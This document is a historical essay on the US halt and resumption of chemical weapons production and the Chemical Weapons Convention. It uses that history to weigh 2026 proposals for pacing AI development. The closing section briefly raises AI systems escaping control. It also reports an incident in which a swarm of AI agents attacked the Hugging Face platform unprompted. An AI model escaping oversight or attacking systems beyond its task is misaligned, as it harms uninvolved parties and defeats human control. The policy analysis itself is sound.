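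The Chemical Materials Agency's *Treaty Milestones*, an Army account of weapons destruction, records that the Army later recycled more than 258,000 of the shells. Many were probably never usable. Each shell needed a filled canister of one of the two components, and the National Academies' *Background and Overview* lists only 56,820 of these at Pine Bluff in 2001. Unless the Army had already disposed of others, it could have assembled fewer than 57,000 complete rounds, less than a quarter of what Meselson had thought a month of war in Europe would require.

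None of the new shells went to Europe. In 1990 the Army moved its old chemical shells from West Germany to Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and did not replace them. The restart produced a modest number of safer shells, but not the aircraft weapon or the European stockpile that supporters had considered essential. It is impossible to know whether the shells deterred anyone. The Soviet Union did not attack NATO with chemical weapons either during the halt or after production resumed.

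### Did the new weapons produce the treaty?

The bargaining-chip argument is that building a weapon gives an adversary a reason to negotiate its abolition. The White House draft of January 1982 expressed the hope that binary weapons would give Moscow an incentive to negotiate, and the Heritage Foundation made a similar case in 1986. The Chemical Materials Agency later credited binary development with helping to bring the Soviet Union into arms reduction talks and to the 1990 agreement.

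There is a reasonable case that resumption helped bring about the treaty. Talks had produced no ban while the United States was making no chemical weapons and Congress was refusing to pay for new ones. Moscow could keep its stocks and plants without facing a new American programme. Congress approved funding for binary weapons, with conditions, in 1985 and 1986, and major Soviet concessions followed within two years.

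But Moscow had been willing to negotiate before the United States began producing binary weapons. In 1974 the National Security Council staff reported that the Soviet government was pressing hard for talks and had submitted a draft that provided for the destruction of existing stocks. Moscow wanted each country to check compliance through its own intelligence. The two governments negotiated directly from 1977 to 1980, and the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library papers attribute the failure of those talks to Soviet resistance to adequate verification. Anyone who argues that binary weapons served as a bargaining chip therefore has to explain why Moscow changed its mind about inspection.

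| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 1984 | Vice President Bush presents a US draft treaty in Geneva that includes short-notice inspections |
| April 1987 | Gorbachev announces that Soviet production has stopped |
| August 1987 | The Soviet Union accepts mandatory inspections of suspected sites |
| October 1987 | Foreign delegations visit the Soviet chemical weapons site at Shikhany |
| December 1987 | The United States resumes production |
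| September 1989 | Washington and Moscow agree to exchange data on their stocks |
| June 1990 | They agree to stop production and destroy most of their weapons |
| May 1991 | President Bush commits the United States to destroying its entire stockpile under a treaty |
| January 1993 | The Chemical Weapons Convention opens for signature |
| April 1997 | The United States ratifies the Convention, which enters into force four days later |

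Gorbachev ended Soviet production and accepted inspections before Pine Bluff made its first shell, so American production cannot have caused either decision. The prospect of production might have, since Soviet officials could follow the votes in Congress and might have wanted to stop the programme before it grew. Minutes or memoranda showing that binary weapons influenced the decisions of 1987 would greatly strengthen this argument, but its American advocates inferred Soviet motives mainly from the timing.

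Gorbachev's wider policy explains the Soviet change on inspection at least as well as resumption does. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection of military exercises, although no new American weapon was at stake. It also accepted inspectors at missile bases in the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, but that treaty is weaker evidence against the bargaining-chip argument because many people credit it to the American missiles NATO had deployed in Europe.

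The 1990 agreement fits the argument better because it came after American production had begun. It required each side to stop production, begin destroying its stocks by the end of 1992 and keep no more than 5,000 tons after 2002. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then cancelled the Bigeye tests and withdrew a request for about $140 million in production funds. But by then the United States had little left to bargain with. A Senate aide told the Los Angeles Times that Congress would almost certainly have cancelled the programmes if the Pentagon had not.

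The agreement never took full effect. By March 1994, according to the GAO, neither country had ratified it and Russia had destroyed none of its chemical weapons. The two countries were still arguing over the number of inspections and the conversion of old plants to civilian use, and Russia said it needed $1 billion in foreign help.

The binary programme also gave Washington weapons it was reluctant to give up. In 1989 the Department of Defense planned to keep 500 tons of binary weapons even eight years after a treaty came into force, with complete elimination only an eventual goal. Many other governments objected to a treaty that would let the United States and the Soviet Union keep chemical weapons while others had to renounce them. In May 1991 Bush dropped the demand to keep some weapons, promising to destroy all American stocks within ten years of the treaty's entry into force and to give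 up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Abandoning the programme that was supposed to provide leverage thus removed a major obstacle to the treaty.

By then the Soviet Union was no longer the main concern. Iraq had used mustard and nerve agents against Iran during the 1980s and against Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. According to the GAO, the number of countries suspected of having or developing chemical weapons rose from five to at least 24 in about a decade. An agreement with Moscow could do little about this spread, but a global treaty might. In January 1989, 149 countries met in Paris and called for a ban. The 1991 war against Iraq, in which coalition troops trained and dressed for chemical attack, made the danger more immediate.

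The end of the Cold War also weakened the military case for chemical weapons. American planners had wanted them mainly for a war against Soviet forces in Germany, which was becoming very unlikely. The chemical industry made a treaty more practical by helping negotiators work out how inspectors could visit commercial plants without exposing trade secrets. American manufacturers later lobbied for ratification, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries that don't join it.

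These explanations can all be partly true. The threat of American production may have made an agreement more attractive to Moscow, but Gorbachev's policy better explains the breakthrough on inspection, and Iraq's attacks better explain the worldwide support that followed.

### What the treaty added

The production halt left the existing stockpile in place and did not bind any other country. The Convention bans the development, production, possession, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Members normally have ten years to destroy their stocks and production plants, and a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks that they do. Inspectors visit declared military sites and civilian chemical plants.

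A member can also demand a challenge inspection, which GAO's *Arms Control* describes as a visit to an undeclared site that one member suspects another of using for chemical weapons. The United States had proposed very broad rights to such inspections in 1984, but it later sought limits to protect its own secret facilities. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

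The treaty's supporters had aimed for entry into force in January 1995, but the Senate did not consent to ratification until 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26. Opponents, including Cheney, who had closed down the binary programme, argued that the treaty could not be verified and that the most dangerous countries would ignore it or stay out.

The United States had already begun destroying its stockpile on Johnston Atoll in July 1990, because Congress had ordered it. The work was expensive, and the country missed both the original treaty deadline of 2007 and an extended one of 2012. It finished in July 2023 at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky. The U.S. Army's *Chemical stockpile destruction milestone leaves lasting legacy* describes this as the first destruction of an entire class of declared weapons of mass destruction under international supervision. The Army disposed of the binary weapons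 much sooner, recycling the shells by 1999 and finishing the neutralisation of their chemicals in 2006. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its declared stock.

The Convention now has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Libya, Iraq and Syria were all outside the treaty in 1994 but later joined.

Membership in the Convention has not prevented violations. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tons. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. OPCW laboratories also confirmed the use of Novichok-type agents against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny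 in 2020. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that samples from the front line in Ukraine contained CS, the tear gas that Nixon had excluded from his 1969 pledge but that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare.

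## What does the episode suggest about restraint in developing AI?

The United States stopped making chemical and biological weapons at about the same time but later resumed making only chemical ones. This contrast is more useful for thinking about AI than the chemical halt alone, because readers can compare a halt that lasted with one that did not.

### Why the biological renunciation lasted

Soviet good conduct does not explain the difference. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then violated it. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, Russian president Boris Yeltsin later admitted that the country had kept its offensive programme throughout the Cold War. American officials had suspected this. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed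 infected meat, but Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

The convention gave other members little help in dealing with suspected violations. A government that suspects one can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there and Russia still does. Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

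The Reagan administration formally accused Moscow in 1984 of violating the convention, yet it did not try to bring back American biological weapons. At the same time it was asking Congress for new chemical weapons to counter the same adversary. The two programmes differed in at least five ways that might account for this:

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Slow and hard to control, with nuclear weapons already available for strategic retaliation | Fast enough for the battlefield, and able to force enemy troops into masks and suits |
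| Commitment | Public renunciation of the whole class | Pledge of no first use, but no public promise to stop production |
| Stocks and plants | Stocks destroyed, plants closed or converted | Stocks kept, nerve-agent plants in lay-away |
| Institutional backers | Few, and the Joint Chiefs soon gave way | The Joint Chiefs, the Army and later the White House |
| Treaty | Signed in 1972, in force from 1975 | Signed in 1993, in force from 1997 |

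Nixon ended the biological weapons programme just as 25 years of work were producing results, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Bidgood and Revill (2026) point out in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* that trials on land and at sea had persuaded the Army that it could carry out a large-scale biological attack. But the nuclear arsenal already did most of what biological weapons could do, and many officers were uncomfortable with them.

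The government also made the decision to give up biological weapons hard to undo. It began destroying the stocks in July 1971, before there was a treaty. A Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted site. By the 1980s, a president who wanted biological weapons would have had to withdraw from a treaty and rebuild an industry. By contrast, Reagan broke no promise by resuming chemical production, and he needed only money from Congress and his own certification.

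Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because all five favoured the biological renunciation. Low military value may even explain the other four, since it would have made the Chiefs more willing to give way, the stocks easier to destroy and a treaty easier to sign. Separating the causes would require a case such as a valuable weapon that a government clearly renounced and destroyed. The renunciation held for more than five years before the convention came into force, so it did not depend on a treaty at first. But it was easy to keep in those years because hardly anyone in Washington was pressing for biological weapons.

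### What makes a unilateral step credible?

In a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Bidgood and Revill compared the biological renunciation with two nuclear cases, using declassified documents, memoirs and earlier scholarship. For each case, they looked at international relations, domestic pressure, the state of weapons development, the leaders involved and how they announced the step.

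In the first nuclear case, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and offered to continue the moratorium if the United States joined. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union appeared to have just finished a round of tests while the United States was developing new weapons. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times without the United States joining.

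The second case went much better. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced cuts to short-range nuclear weapons, after sending a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and telephoning him. Gorbachev announced his own cuts about a week later. By then the two leaders knew each other well, and both countries had finished modernising their strategic forces.

Bidgood and Revill advise that if a state wants its rival to reciprocate, it should choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. If it hopes for a treaty, they say it should define exactly what the step covers and carry it out publicly, whether or not anyone follows. They also recommend telling the rival privately beforehand. Because they studied only three American and Soviet cases, they present their findings as hypotheses and warn against generalising too far.

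The biological case supports some of this advice better than the rest. The commitment was clear and the destruction was public, but Nixon gave up little of strategic value, and there is no sign that he consulted Moscow first. The head of a Russian research institute later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them. Soviet diplomats nevertheless changed their position. By August 1970 American negotiators saw signs that Moscow might accept a separate biological treaty, and a year later the two governments presented identical drafts, much weaker than the British original. Together with Yeltsin's admission, this suggests that the American example helped make the Soviet Union willing to sign a separate treaty but did not end its weapons programme.

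The study covers the renunciation of biological weapons, not the halt in chemical production. It mentions American chemical weapons as a capability that the renunciation preserved. The halt barely fits the study's definition of a unilateral initiative, since the government never announced a halt and kept most of the arsenal. The halt would also fall short if judged by the study's advice. It had no stated scope, the armed forces gave up little while they waited for binary munitions, and the Army could have restarted its old plants within about a year.

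Bidgood and Revill also suggest that unilateral steps may be more workable once development or production of a weapon has levelled off. This fits the chemical case better. The US stopped production in a lull between two generations of chemical munitions, and the Joint Chiefs began pressing to resume it when the binary shell was nearly ready.

### The proposals of 2026

People who want to slow AI development have mostly cited other precedents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, compares his plan for outside evaluators to bank supervision. Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of such companies, mention nuclear chain reactions and the splitting of the atom. The letter's statement does not refer to chemical weapons. Any parallel with the production halt is therefore an inference from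 the history and can't be attributed to these writers.

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the letter in July, and the number of signatories later rose to 1,171. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not promise to slow down themselves, and they write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

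Anthropic had taken a similar view in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country stopped on the same terms. Amodei's September essay rejected a halt to training but committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. He called this access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

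Amodei (2026) goes further in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on using AI to build better AI, and a limit on how fast capabilities advance. For the fourth, he suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The federal law would be a minimum, and Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

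Anthropic has also adopted some measures on its own, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, and it has delayed training its next model from November until at least January. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

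Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project wants more restraint in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What ends the restraint | How to check others |
|---|---|---|---|
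| July letter | Nobody yet | Not specified | New tools, still to be developed |
| Anthropic's own steps | Anthropic | A fixed date or the company's own decision | No check on rivals |
| Amodei's proposed law | Companies at or near the frontier under US law | The end of the waiting period, which an agency could lengthen, or adequate gains in safety | Evaluators, testing and incident reports at home; export controls to hold back China |
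| Lifland's pause | American developers first, China if it agrees | Failure of the talks, if China seems determined to race | Terms still to be negotiated |

Anthropic's voluntary steps are the closest parallel to the chemical halt, because the organisation that imposed them can lift them. They are clearer than the halt, since the company has announced what they cover and how long they last, but most are easy to reverse. The company's choice of what to give up alone also resembles Nixon's in 1969. He renounced the weapons that mattered less and kept the ones the Joint Chiefs valued more. Anthropic has accepted a two-week wait by itself but leaves the longer wait to joint action, which would apply to its competitors too.

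Lifland's model gives rough estimates of the delay these measures would cause. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, though Lifland says the estimates for this wait are highly uncertain. A 14-day wait applied over the same period would delay it by about two weeks. Postponing one training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

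### How far the analogy goes

Chemical weapons production needed money from Congress, so supporters had to win in both chambers, while opponents could block it in either one. A divided Congress therefore helped keep the plants idle. It would not stop AI companies, which raise private money and can continue development unless Congress passes a law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Columbia University professor Steven Cohen says in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) that the Trump administration would veto any regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

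The US government was also the only lawful customer for American chemical munitions, so one decision could stop production nationwide. Several private companies build frontier AI, and Amodei warns that one company's defection could put the public at risk. Two suppliers refused to sell an ingredient for the chemical weapons, which added to the Army's delays, but an AI company that holds back has much less influence if customers can turn to a competitor.

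The chemical halt also lasted 18 years partly because the Army still had its old munitions and lost little by waiting. AI developers cannot expect similar conditions. A company that pauses keeps its existing models, but their value depends on what competitors release next. According to Parekh's account of the November essay, the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and China is seldom more than a year behind them.

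Nerve-agent shells had almost no civilian use, while Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases. This makes a general halt to AI development much harder to justify, though it need not rule out narrower limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but allows the civilian chemical industry to operate under inspection. Anthropic's waiting period also limits only some uses, since the company may still apply a new model to safety and security work. But such limits are harder to enforce in AI, because the same model can do both permitted and restricted research on the same computers.

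In one respect, the chemical case may make restraint in AI look harder than it is. American chemical weapons mainly threatened enemies, apart from accidents in storage and transport. An AI system that escapes control could harm its developer's own country first, so slowing down may be worthwhile even if nobody else does so. Amodei cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. In this way AI is more like biological weapons, since Nixon gave their "potentially uncontrollable consequences" as a reason to renounce them. But AI, unlike biological weapons, is already very useful to the people who would have to restrain its development.

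Amodei's idea of blocking models until safety catches up with their capabilities requires someone to decide when a developer has met that condition. In the chemical case, the President who wanted the weapons issued the certifications, and it took Congress's auditors to show that the Pentagon had discounted failed tests of the Bigeye bomb. Embedded evaluators could do similar work inside AI companies, as long as they can publish their findings and the companies cannot choose or dismiss them.

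Lifland's proposal relies on stopping work to get a rival to negotiate, which reverses the bargaining-chip argument of the 1980s. The chemical halt is weak evidence against this approach, since Washington never offered it to Moscow as a first move. Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests is a closer and more discouraging precedent, because the Reagan administration did not trust him enough to stop testing too. A pause in American AI development would meet the same distrust in Beijing, especially if the United States tightened chip export controls at the same time.
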